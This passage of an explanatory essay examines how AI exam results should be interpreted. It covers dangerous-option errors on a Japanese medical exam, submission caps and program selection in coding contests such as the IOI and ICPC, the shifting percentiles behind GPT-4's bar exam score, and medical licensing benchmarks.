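Early models sometimes made such choices. In one question, a dying man with lung cancer begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose to help him die at once, which is illegal in Japan. The doctor should have asked why he felt that way. Kasai and colleagues tested several systems on the six exams from 2018 to 2023. Only GPT-4 and a version of ChatGPT that first translated the questions into English stayed within the limit of three on every exam. GPT-4 passed all six. About a quarter of the questions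 came with images, which these models couldn't see, but correct guesses on them still earned full marks.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested on the 2019 and 2025 exams did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of the questions correctly. All four passed both exams, and none selected a prohibited choice.

That is a clear improvement, but it rests on too few questions to rule out error rates that would be alarming in a clinic. Liu and colleagues count about ten questions with prohibited choices per exam, or about twenty over the two years. A model that chose the prohibited option 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it on all twenty. Kasai and colleagues count more than 25 prohibited choices per exam. If those fell on 25 separate questions per exam, or 50 over the two years, a model that chose the prohibited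 option about 6% of the time would have the same 5% chance of avoiding it on all of them.

Liu and colleagues also found 31 errors in which a model selected several options, always including the correct one, although only one was allowed. Zero may be the right mark, since a doctor who can't decide between two treatments still has to choose. But the instruction to choose one option came at the start of each section of the exam, and the researchers put most questions into a fresh chat without extra instructions. The models may never have seen that instruction, in which case some of those zeros reflect how the researchers gave the exam.

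Avoiding a dangerous option is also easier than recognising one, because a candidate who knows the right answer needn't think about the others. Yano, Ohashi and colleagues (2025), in *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options*, tested the two abilities separately on 15 questions from the Japanese exam. OpenAI's o1 answered all 15 correctly in Japanese, but identified the prohibited option in only 13. GPT-4 answered 12 correctly and identified the prohibited option in 11. The sample is tiny, but the difference matters to a patient who asks whether a particular treatment is safe, because answering her requires recognising a dangerous option.

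## Repeated attempts: coding contests

Unlike a medical licensing exam, which accepts one answer to each question, a coding contest lets contestants submit a program, learn that it failed and try again. This rarely distorts human results, because people need much of the session to write another program. A model can write hundreds in the same time, so its score can depend on how many it is allowed to submit and what feedback it gets after each failure.

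### How three contests score a program

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school pupils work alone on three problems a day for two days, with five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. An early subtask might use lists of a hundred numbers, which a slow method can handle, while the last might use lists of a million. Under the IOI's 2025 rules, a program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any of that subtask's tests, so failing one test can lose all the subtask's points. A contestant's score on a problem is the sum of her best scores on each subtask across all her submissions. If one program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks and another scores 0 and 40, she gets 70, although each program alone would get only 40.

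A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, normally no more than one a minute. After each submission she sees her score on every subtask and the reason for one failure, such as a wrong output or a timeout, but not the test itself. Using all 300 submissions across the six problems in ten hours would mean submitting one every two minutes, far too fast for anyone writing serious solutions. The cap therefore hardly restricts honest work by a person, and mainly limits how much she could learn about the hidden tests by probing the judge.

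At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a program earns full credit or none, and penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. For each solved problem, the penalty is the time until the judge accepted the team's program, plus twenty minutes for each rejected attempt. *49th ICPC World Finals Results*, by pykello, quotes part of the 2025 scoreboard. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved one problem after 298 minutes and two rejected attempts, for a penalty of 298 + 2 × 20 = 338 minutes. The three students on a team also share one computer, so when one of them types up a bad idea, it delays another's program.

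Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent live contests, rewards speed. Suppose a problem starts at 1,000 points and loses 4 a minute, with 50 deducted for each rejected program. Someone who solves it after 30 minutes and one failure scores 1,000 − 120 − 50 = 830. The site ranks contestants by total points and uses their ranks to update their ratings, which carry over between contests. The time penalty suits people who work on one problem at a time, but a model can start on every problem in the first minute.

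When the IOI judges a program, it adds up the running time of all the program's threads, so two threads that run for 5 seconds each count as 10 seconds. It has no similar rule for contestants, since a person can't work on two things at once.

### Generating, choosing and submitting

If a model has a chance p of writing a correct program on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

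1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.02 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 95% chance would take 149 attempts.

As with draft proofs, the 64% is the chance that at least one of the fifty programs is correct. If the contest accepts only one submission and the model picks it at random, the model's chance of solving the problem is still 2%. If the model can test its programs and finds a correct one 60% of the time when there is one, its chance is about 38%. If it may submit all fifty, its chance is the full 64% even if it can't tell a right program from a wrong one, because the judge checks them all.

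Feedback can also improve later attempts. Suppose the model submits its fifty programs in five rounds of ten, and feedback raises its chance per attempt from 2% in the first round to 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% in the later rounds. Its chance of solving the problem is then about 87%.

These calculations need the right p for each problem, because an average over many problems can mislead. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts overall might have a 20% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. Fifty attempts at every problem would then solve about 10% of the problems, rather than the 64% calculated from the average.

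The formula describes people poorly because their attempts aren't independent. A pupil learns something even from a bare "wrong answer", and her second program is usually her first one with a bug fixed.

### OpenAI's olympiad systems of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the same limits as the pupils, ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes its method. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and generated 10,000 programs for it. It also generated test inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then submitted the best program from the best group. Once feedback showed that it had solved a subtask, it stopped working on that subtask and discarded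 programs for harder subtasks whose outputs differed from the accepted program's.

It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection method, and the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

The system had generated programs that could score 362 points if the good ones were picked out. Choosing at random would score 206 points fewer, and the system's selection method recovered only 57 of those points. The 362 would be misleading as a contest result, because submitting 10,000 programs for a single problem would take almost seven days at one a minute.

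A later model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with only 50 submissions each, although this was a retrospective test and not a live entry. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 had learned to do some of the checking within each attempt. For some problems, it wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. o1-ioi had scored 213 under the same submission limit, so the improvement was much larger than a comparison with its 362, scored without that limit, would suggest.

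OpenAI's Codeforces tests from the same period show how much good selection can add. The company had o3 generate 1,162 programs for each of 102 problems, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to ten. On 14 of the problems, only 1 to 25 of the programs were correct, at most about 2% of them. Submitting ten random programs for each of these 14 problems would have solved about one problem on average, while submitting the top-ranked programs solved seven. On 23 other problems, none of the 1,162 programs was correct, so no selection method could have helped.

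### The 2025 ICPC finals

In September 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, while the best human team solved 11. The system had the same problem file and five-hour limit as the students and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025).

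That makes 20 submissions for 12 problems. The winning human team made 14 on the seven solved problems in the part of the scoreboard that pykello quotes. The machine therefore relied on the judge no more than the students did, and it did not win by submitting large numbers of guesses.

The number of submissions doesn't include programs that the system generated and discarded. At least two models, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, generated solutions. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and the experimental model solved the last one. Willison adds that the system could run code but had no internet access.

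Using several models is less odd at the ICPC than it would be at the IOI, since the human entrants also compete in teams. But unlike the models, the students had to share a keyboard. A customer with access only to GPT-5 couldn't have reproduced the perfect score.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-medal result for a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved 10 of the 12 problems. One of them was Problem C, which no human team solved.

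Nemotron-Cascade 2, a much smaller model from the chip company NVIDIA, also solved 10 of the 2025 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the paper describing it, reports that it solved eight of them "within only 100 submissions". A team that solved a problem on its hundredth submission would receive 99 × 20 = 1,980 penalty minutes for the failures alone, more than the winning team's 1,478 for the whole contest. Penalty minutes only break ties, so they don't matter to a developer who reports the number of problems solved. Two systems that both score 10 may therefore differ greatly in how many wrong programs they submit.

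The ICPC scheduled its 2026 finals for 15–20 November in Dubai. The ICPC scores that NVIDIA's researchers published in March and September 2026 are for the 2025 problems.

### The informatics olympiads of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system made up of several general-purpose models finished behind only five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. It kept to the 50-submission cap, but the online category it competed in relied on the honour system (IOI International Committee, *Minutes of 23 July to 3 August Meetings at IOI 2025*, 2025).

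NVIDIA's work shows more clearly how the cap, selection and feedback affect a score. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Nano-CC, and a much larger one, Ultra-CC, on contest problems. They tested both on the 2025 IOI, whose problems they had excluded from training. In each round, the model generated up to 200 programs per problem, software picked ten that differed from one another, and the judge scored them. The next round's prompt included the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs. The table gives average scores out of 600. The gold-medal threshold was 438.3.

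| Programs submitted per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One | 291 | 304 |
| Ten chosen from 200, without feedback | 361 | 344 |
| All 200 | 461 | 505 |
| Fifty over five rounds, with feedback | 468 | 502 |

Both models fall well short of the gold-medal threshold in the first two rows and pass it in the last two. The smaller model is ahead when the software chooses ten programs without feedback, but the larger one is ahead by 34 points after five rounds with feedback. Some of the improvement comes from generating more programs, since five rounds produce up to 1,000 instead of 200.

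The kind of feedback also matters. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, repeated rounds raised the average number of problems Ultra-CC solved from 9.0 to 9.6, with no improvement after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare rejection gives the model less information than the IOI's score for each subtask.

They ran a version of Ultra-CC on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, in an unofficial and unsupervised test. It scored 535.4, and the gold-medal threshold was 361.12. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27.

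The system worked under the pupils' time limit and submission cap, using up to 760 NVIDIA chips. For each problem, it could generate four rounds of 200 programs and a last round of 1,000, then choose 50 of the 1,800 to submit. Before the last ten submissions, it ran the candidate programs on 100 test inputs it had generated and ranked them with a scoring script it had written.

To generate so many programs in time, the researchers stored the model's numbers at lower precision. On the 2025 problems, this lowered the score with one program per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%, but the model ran 3.7 times as fast. Accepting worse programs to get more of them was sensible under the IOI's rules, but it would have been a mistake in a contest that allowed one submission.

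Luck plays some part in any single run. In five later runs on the same problems with the standard procedure, the system averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The average is well above Xu's score, but the worst run is slightly below it. Xu's score also comes from a single attempt, and he might have done better or worse on another day. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

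By October 2026 the best models could earn perfect scores without the extra submissions. Vals AI gives each model the materials a contestant would have and lets it write and run its own tests, but the model gets no feedback from the judge and submits only one final program per problem. In this respect the test is harder than the pupils' contest. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra earned their perfect scores under these conditions, on three years of problems that included the 2026 set, which came out after the models were trained.

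Of the 46 models on the leaderboard, 29 scored below 60%, and a different submission rule could change their scores considerably. An earlier version of the test let models use the grader during an attempt. Vals AI keeps those results on a separate leaderboard because the two sets are not comparable.

### Ratings for models that never enter a contest

People normally get a Codeforces rating by competing in live contests, so developers who want to compare a model with the site's users estimate what its rating would have been. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains how OpenAI did this with 12 past contests.

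The company let the model submit up to ten programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests. It then had to decide how many points the model would have earned, since points depend on speed. It used the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failures. The total gave the model a hypothetical rank in each contest. Finally, OpenAI looked for the rating that would make those ranks most likely, given the ratings of the human contestants. In a system of this kind, a contestant with rating A finishes ahead of one with rating B with probability

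1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

The o1-ioi model had an estimated rating of 1807. The rating rose to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, and to 2214 with the full selection method. By the formula, the model with full selection would finish ahead of the same model without any selection about 91% of the time. A rating therefore describes a model together with its selection method. The o3 model's rating was 2724, which would have placed it among the site's top 200 active users.

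Using median times was meant to be fair to people. OpenAI noted that a model can attempt all the problems at once, and that using o3's real thinking time on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. But the median covers only people who solved the problem. If only a dozen did, the median solver is probably among the best programmers in the world rather than a typical contestant, and the model gets credit for working at about that person's speed.

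The model also gets slightly more feedback in this estimate than people get. During a contest, human entrants see only whether a program passed a preliminary set of tests, and they can't fix it if it later fails the full set. The simulated model could submit another program after failing the full tests. OpenAI argued that the preliminary tests in these contests are usually strong, so the advantage should be small. Its results support this, since o3 solved 72 of the 102 problems, 61 of them with only one submission.

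A larger omission is that the simulation doesn't include the decisions contestants make about their time, such as whether to spend the last forty minutes starting a hard problem, repairing a rejected program or checking an earlier one. It also leaves out one contest because an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, was inconvenient to grade.

Developers' percentile estimates for similar ratings can also differ. OpenAI placed its o1 model's rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile of users, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists a rating of 1681 at the 93rd. NVIDIA used contests from 2025 and probably compared the rating with a different set of users.

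### What hidden tests can settle

People who favour coding contests can reply that the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a program is correct. The judge runs the program on inputs that the contestant hasn't seen, and a confident tone doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over essays and proofs, where even expert markers disagree about how many marks an answer deserves.

The reply depends on good tests. IOI contestants can inspect the tests after each day and appeal against their scores, and the organisers can correct the data and regrade everyone. Tests that outsiders collect for a benchmark may be less reliable. *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark of recent informatics olympiads, uses the official tests because many coding benchmarks have weak tests or include leaked problems. Ficek and colleagues removed problems from their training collection when a supposedly correct solution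 failed. OpenAI submitted programs for the hardest Codeforces problems to the site to check that its own copy of the judge gave the same verdicts.

Repeated submissions increase the chance that weak tests will accept a wrong program. Suppose each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, and a model submits 50 different ones. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or nearly 40%. For a pupil who submits three wrong programs, the probability is about 3%.

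A contestant could also use feedback to work out the hidden tests and write a program that passes only those. The IOI treats this as cheating if the program would solve significantly fewer cases on an equivalent set of tests. Anyone who doubts a machine's result can apply the same standard by running its accepted programs on fresh tests.

Even perfect tests show only that particular programs work. In the IOI example above, the contestant's 70 points came from two programs worth 40 each. Combining scores is a reasonable way to reward a pupil for solving parts of a problem, but it doesn't help a customer who needs one working program. She also needs to know how likely the system is to produce a correct program next time, and how to recognise one.

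Sometimes a user can easily tell whether a program is correct. A company that wants a faster version of an old program can often run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. It can let a model try hundreds of times, so a score that allows many submissions is a fair guide to what the company would get. Someone who asks for a new program usually has no such way to check it. A score like Vals AI's, based on one final program that the model had to check for itself, is more useful to that person.

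## Percentiles and pass marks: the bar exam

A program's score in an informatics olympiad depends only on which hidden tests it passed, but examiners adjust bar exam scores for the difficulty of the questions and for other candidates' marks. A percentile then compares the score with those of a chosen group of people. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 placed in the top tenth or a little above the middle, depending on the group chosen.

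### From answers to a score out of 400

Each half of the Uniform Bar Exam, multiple choice and written, is worth 200 points. In the multiple-choice half, a candidate's raw score is the number of correct answers. Some versions are harder than others, so examiners convert raw scores into scaled scores that should mean the same thing on every version. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, used an unofficial conversion for a practice exam on which GPT-4 answered about 151 of the 200 questions correctly. The conversion multiplies that raw score by 190/200, which gives about 144, and then uses a chart to convert the result to a scaled score of 158.

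Written answers need another method, because some markers are more generous than others. Markers usually give each answer a raw mark out of six. The state then adjusts the marks so that they have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores:

scaled written score = M + S × (e − m)/s.

Here e is the candidate's average mark, m and s are the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the candidates' marks, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of their multiple-choice scores. Suppose M is 143.8, S is 18, and a candidate averages 4.2 out of six. If the whole group averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, her scaled score is 143.8 + 18 × 0.2/0.6, or about 150. If the markers are more generous and the group averages 4.4, her scaled score drops to about 138.

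*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) lists state pass marks from 260 to 273 for the two halves of the exam combined. Someone who scored 268 would have passed in New York but failed in Arizona. States also change their pass marks. FindLaw reports that Washington's supreme court lowered its mark by six points and let people who had sat the exam since 2020 reapply with their old scores.

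A percentile is the percentage of the norm group who scored lower. Martínez estimates that a total score of 280 is at the 73rd percentile among people who take the exam in February, the 48th among those who take it in July, and only the 15th among first-time candidates who pass.

### How GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had run the simulation with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal software company. Casetext had a commercial interest in the result because its new legal assistant ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023).

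Their draft paper was mainly about the total score of 297, which OpenAI gave as 298. It mentioned the percentile in a footnote, which said that a chart from a recent exam put GPT-4's score close to the 90th percentile. OpenAI's technical report gave sources for its other exam percentiles but none for this one. It also described its percentiles as conservative.

The figure changed as other people repeated it. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Illinois Tech, Katz's own university, reported that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam" and placed in the 90th percentile. The 75% was its score on the multiple-choice half, while the percentile was for the whole exam. Bucerius Law School, where Katz also has a post, put the same result in the top 15%.

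The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for total scores, so people relied on charts that Illinois had released for its own similar exam until 2019. Martínez found that a total score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. The state's pass rate was 68% in July 2022 and 43% in February 2023.

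### The same score against four groups

Martínez compared GPT-4's scores with those of four groups of test-takers. The February and July percentiles come from the Illinois charts, and the others are his estimates from national data and New York's pass rate. The table shows each group's median total score, followed by GPT-4's percentile in that group.

| Norm group | Median total | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written (140) |
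|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 264 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 282 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 288 | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 301 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

A short calculation reproduces the lower two rows. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Martínez assumed the same average for the written half because states scale written scores to multiple-choice scores, so the average total is 287.6. His results imply standard deviations of about 18 points for each half and 35 for the total. If scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's total is (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than 62% of first-time candidates. Its score on the written half is (140 − 143.8)/18 = −0.21 standard deviations from the average, which is higher than 42%.

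To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed the first-time candidates who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. They made up about 31% of the group. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 outscored 62, including the 31 who were removed. It therefore outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or about 45%. His abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his results section and this calculation both give the 45th.

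The Illinois charts fit the same pattern. With July's median of 282 and a standard deviation of 35, GPT-4's score of 298 would be at the 68th percentile, which matches the chart. February's median is 18 points lower and its scores are closer together, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the same score is near the 90th percentile.

GPT-4's written percentile among people who passed is probably a little too low. Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half the pass mark, but a candidate with 130 on the written half and 145 on the other passes with 275. He acknowledged that it was implausible to assume no one passes with a written score below 135. If the correlation between scores on the two halves is 0.7, GPT-4's written score would be at about the 19th percentile instead of the 15th.

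Katz and Bommarito rejected the critique. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the number of repeaters in February. On the July chart, the 90th percentile is a total of 320, 22 points above GPT-4's score. The main text of their final paper (2024) gives no percentile for the whole exam.

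The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are a good group for a claim about new law graduates, and people who passed are better for one about new lawyers. None of the four groups supports a claim about experienced lawyers, many of whom would do badly on an exam they last studied for twenty years ago. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* confused two of the groups, presenting the 48th and 15th percentiles as comparisons with first-time candidates when they were comparisons with people who had passed.

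A norm group can also change from year to year. Georgia's pass rate fell from 73.3% in July 2025 to 64% in July 2026, according to Law360's *Georgia's July Bar Exam Pass Rate Drops to 64%*. If Uniform Bar Exam scores fell by a similar amount, with the same pass mark and spread, the average total would drop by about nine points. A score of 298 would then rise from the 62nd to the 71st percentile of first-time candidates, even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

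Fewer than half of the candidates passed the California bar exam in July 2026, the lowest share since 2018. Some law professors partly blame students' reliance on AI, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل الذكاء الاصطناعي السبب.. رسوب نصف المتقدمين لامتحان مزاولة المحاماة بكاليفورنيا*. If they are right, students' use of AI is lowering the human scores that AI systems are ranked against, which raises the percentile of any given machine score.

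### Marking essays outside the exam

These percentiles all depend on GPT-4's scores being correct. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score. Over 50 runs of the practice exam, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study.

The prompt made more difference. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, for a scaled score of about 150. When he added sample questions with worked answers, it got 79.5% right, for a scaled score of about 164. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

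The written score is much less certain. Official markers are trained and use a detailed guide to each question. Before marking, they practise on 30 anonymous sample answers until they agree on what each mark means. In the original study, two co-authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "good" answers published by Maryland. Maryland doesn't say what marks those answers received, only that the people who wrote them had passed.

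The two markers also knew they were marking a machine's work. They gave some answers to other lawyers without saying who wrote them, and those lawyers' marks were the same or higher. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the other lawyers don't appear to have had the official guides or training either.

GPT-4 had another advantage on the essay questions, because the researchers split each one into its parts, lightly reworded them and gave them to the model one at a time. They did this because the model wrote more detailed answers that way. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide half an hour among its parts.

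The scaling is a bigger problem. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of six, and the researchers converted this directly into 70% of the 200 points, or 140. The official method would have required the average and spread of the marks that the same markers gave other candidates. In the earlier example, 4.2 became either 150 or 138, depending on how generous the markers were. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at about the 63rd and 37th percentiles. Martínez suspected that the true written score was lower than 140, but the missing information could have raised or lowered it. The researchers could have settled this by mixing GPT-4's answers in with real candidates' answers for marking, as in the University of Reading experiment.

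The conclusion that GPT-4 passed is much more reliable than any percentile. It scored 158 on multiple choice, so it needed only 112 from the written half to reach a pass mark of 270. Under the researchers' conversion, 112 is an average of about 3.4 out of six, so the pass would be wrong only if they had overmarked every answer by more than three-quarters of a point. But overmarking every answer by about a quarter of a point would have added nine points to the written score, and without those points GPT-4 falls from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half.

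### Candidates who only need to pass

Martínez also argues that bar candidates have little reason to score as high as they can. He compares the exam to a military fitness test, as Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. A recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if she could. Similarly, a law graduate with a job waiting gains almost nothing by scoring 340 instead of 300.

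This is persuasive for high scores, but less so for scores near the pass mark. A candidate can't aim precisely at 270, because her score depends partly on which questions come up. Suppose luck gives her score a standard deviation of ten points. If she prepares just enough to average 270, she has an even chance of failing. For a 95% chance of passing, she has to prepare well enough to average about 286, which is close to the actual average for first-time candidates.

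Ordinary candidates therefore have good reason to work hard. The incentive weakens once they are comfortably above the pass mark, and it is weakest around the 90th percentile, where OpenAI claimed GPT-4 scored. The people a model has to beat to get there could probably have scored higher if their careers had depended on it, though how much higher is unknown.

Law schools reward high scores on the LSAT, their admission test, so LSAT percentiles are better evidence than bar exam percentiles of what people can do when they try. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 gained 40 percentile points over its predecessor on the LSAT and 80 on the bar exam. The weaker competition on the February bar exam is probably one reason for the difference.

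LSAT percentiles have also become less useful because newer models outscore nearly all human test takers, and a percentile can't show which of those models is better. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that five of six leading models answered more than 97% of over 1,000 questions correctly. Percentiles also differ little near the top of the bar exam. Martínez estimates that going from 350 to 370 moves a first-time candidate only from the 96th percentile to the 99th.

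### Bar exams in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 is several generations old, and later models do much better on legal multiple-choice questions. Written answers remained harder for them for a while. In February 2025 the lawyer Ralph Losey informally tested newer reasoning models on a bar essay. In EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025), he judged them better than GPT-4 but "still just average".

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) provides stronger evidence from India. It compares models with each exam's top scorer, which is about as demanding a norm group as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 25 marks on one of them. The written comparison used the exam for advocates who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Across three papers, all five graders gave the human more marks than Gemini, with margins from 9 to 50, though three of the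 five put Gemini ahead on the ethics paper. A model that scores below the top scorer could still beat almost everyone else.

In Taiwan, passing the bar exam depends partly on how other candidates score. Future lawyers need to finish in the top 33%, so an answer paper that passes one year could fail the next. In *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), five of 13 models met the lawyers' threshold, but none met the threshold for judges and prosecutors, an exam that only 1% to 2% of candidates pass. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' essays against official lists of required points, whereas human examiners marked the essays behind the thresholds. If the two models marked more generously than the examiners, some of the five might not have passed under human marking. Both were also among the 13 models tested, although the researchers averaged their marks to reduce any favouritism.

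Researchers can copy more of the official process than Katz and Bommarito did. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar essays, gave AI markers the official model answer and the grading regulation that Thai examiners use, which sorts answers into eight levels. This supplies the missing guide, but software and examiners may still use the levels differently, so researchers still need to have both mark the same scripts.

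By 2026, developers of legal AI were testing more than whether a model picks the right option. According to LawNext (2026), the company Descrybe gave its own system and three general models 200 multiple-choice bar questions, and also checked whether each system identified and applied the right legal rule. Descrybe reported that its own system, which it was selling, did best, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Checking the reasoning is still useful because the official exam gives full credit for a lucky guess.

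Models that score alike on short questions can differ widely on longer tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, describes tests of ten models on many kinds of legal work. On LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, Snowdon-1.0-Large scored 82.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.8%. On a benchmark in which models carry out legal work as agents, Snowdon scored 56.3% and Opus 86.9%. A law firm choosing between them by LegalBench score would have picked the model that did much worse on longer assignments.

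The American bar exam is changing too. The NCBE introduced the NextGen exam in a few jurisdictions in July 2026 and will give the old exam for the last time in February 2028. The new exam lasts nine hours instead of twelve and has a different score scale. Oregon set its pass mark at 615 for the first sitting and 620 after that. GPT-4's score of 298 on the old exam can't be compared with these pass marks without a table that converts old scores to new ones.

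NCBE's *NextGen Research Brief* says that one aim of a full-length, nine-hour trial of the exam is to collect data for a table that converts old bar exam scores to NextGen scores. The table should work reasonably well for people, because most candidates who do well on one half of the old exam also do well on the other. GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice and the 42nd on written answers. If the new exam weights these two skills differently from the old one, a model with such uneven scores could do much better or worse than the table predicts, so a developer who wants a NextGen score should test the model on the NextGen exam.

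Its percentile would also need careful reading in the first few years, since the norm group would be candidates from the states that adopted the exam early.

### What a pass permits

In the United States, passing the bar exam is only one step toward becoming a lawyer. Most candidates have spent at least seven years at university, including law school, and most jurisdictions require a separate exam in professional ethics. The state checks candidates' character, which can involve looking into criminal records, debts and past dishonesty. The state's highest court then decides whether to admit them. The Bar Examiner, the NCBE's magazine, says that the courts, admission authorities and makers of the exam share responsibility for licensing. New lawyers usually start under the supervision of experienced ones, though most states don't require it.

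The exam doesn't test whether a candidate can calm a frightened client or keep a secret. A law graduate has had some practice at such things, or at least some chance to show whether she can do them, while a model that scores 298 has met only the exam requirement.

The exam also tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state. A graduate who knows the principles can be expected to look up the local rules, but a model may confidently apply the general rule. One question in the Taiwanese study concerned a widower who had given one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other the same amount for his business. He died leaving NT$3 million. Under Taiwanese law, the business gift counts as part of the estate, so the son who studied abroad receives half of NT$4.5 million, or NT$2.25 million. All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 split the NT$3 million in half.

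When GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, the NCBE responded that lawyers have skills from education and experience that AI "cannot currently match", as Karen Sloan of Reuters reported. Critics of the exam could reply that if a machine can pass without those skills, the exam doesn't test them in people either. That is largely true, though the exam still keeps out people who don't know enough law. Andreas Oranje wrote in the NCBE's magazine that he was surprised and disappointed that GPT-4 hadn't got a perfect score.

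A law firm can still use the bar exam to screen models. A model that fails, as GPT-3.5 did, is a poor choice for general legal questions, and one that passes comfortably is worth testing on the firm's own work. Katz and colleagues hoped that models like GPT-4 would make legal help cheaper and easier to get, but they recommended that people check their output. A lawyer who neglects a client can be sued or lose her licence, but a model can't, so the lawyer or company that uses it is responsible for its mistakes.

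## What a few hundred questions can stand for: medical exams

Like the bar exam, a medical licensing exam is only one of the requirements a person must meet before practising. Researchers can check whether a machine that passes the exam also does well in medical practice, for example by testing it on hospital records of real cases or by having volunteers try out its advice.

Current models answer nearly all licensing questions correctly. The most common benchmark, MedQA, takes its questions from the American licensing exam. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on its 1,273 test questions. The pass mark for people is about 60%, and human experts score about 87%. All fourteen models passed. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 94.7% each. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored 91.9%. The study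 included no models from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable families, which might have scored higher.

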